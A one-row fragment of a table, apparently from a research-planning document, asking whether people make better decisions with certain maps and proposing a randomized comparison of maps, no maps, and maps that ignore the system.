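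| Do people make better decisions with these maps? | No | Randomly assign people to see the maps, no maps, or maps that ignore the system |
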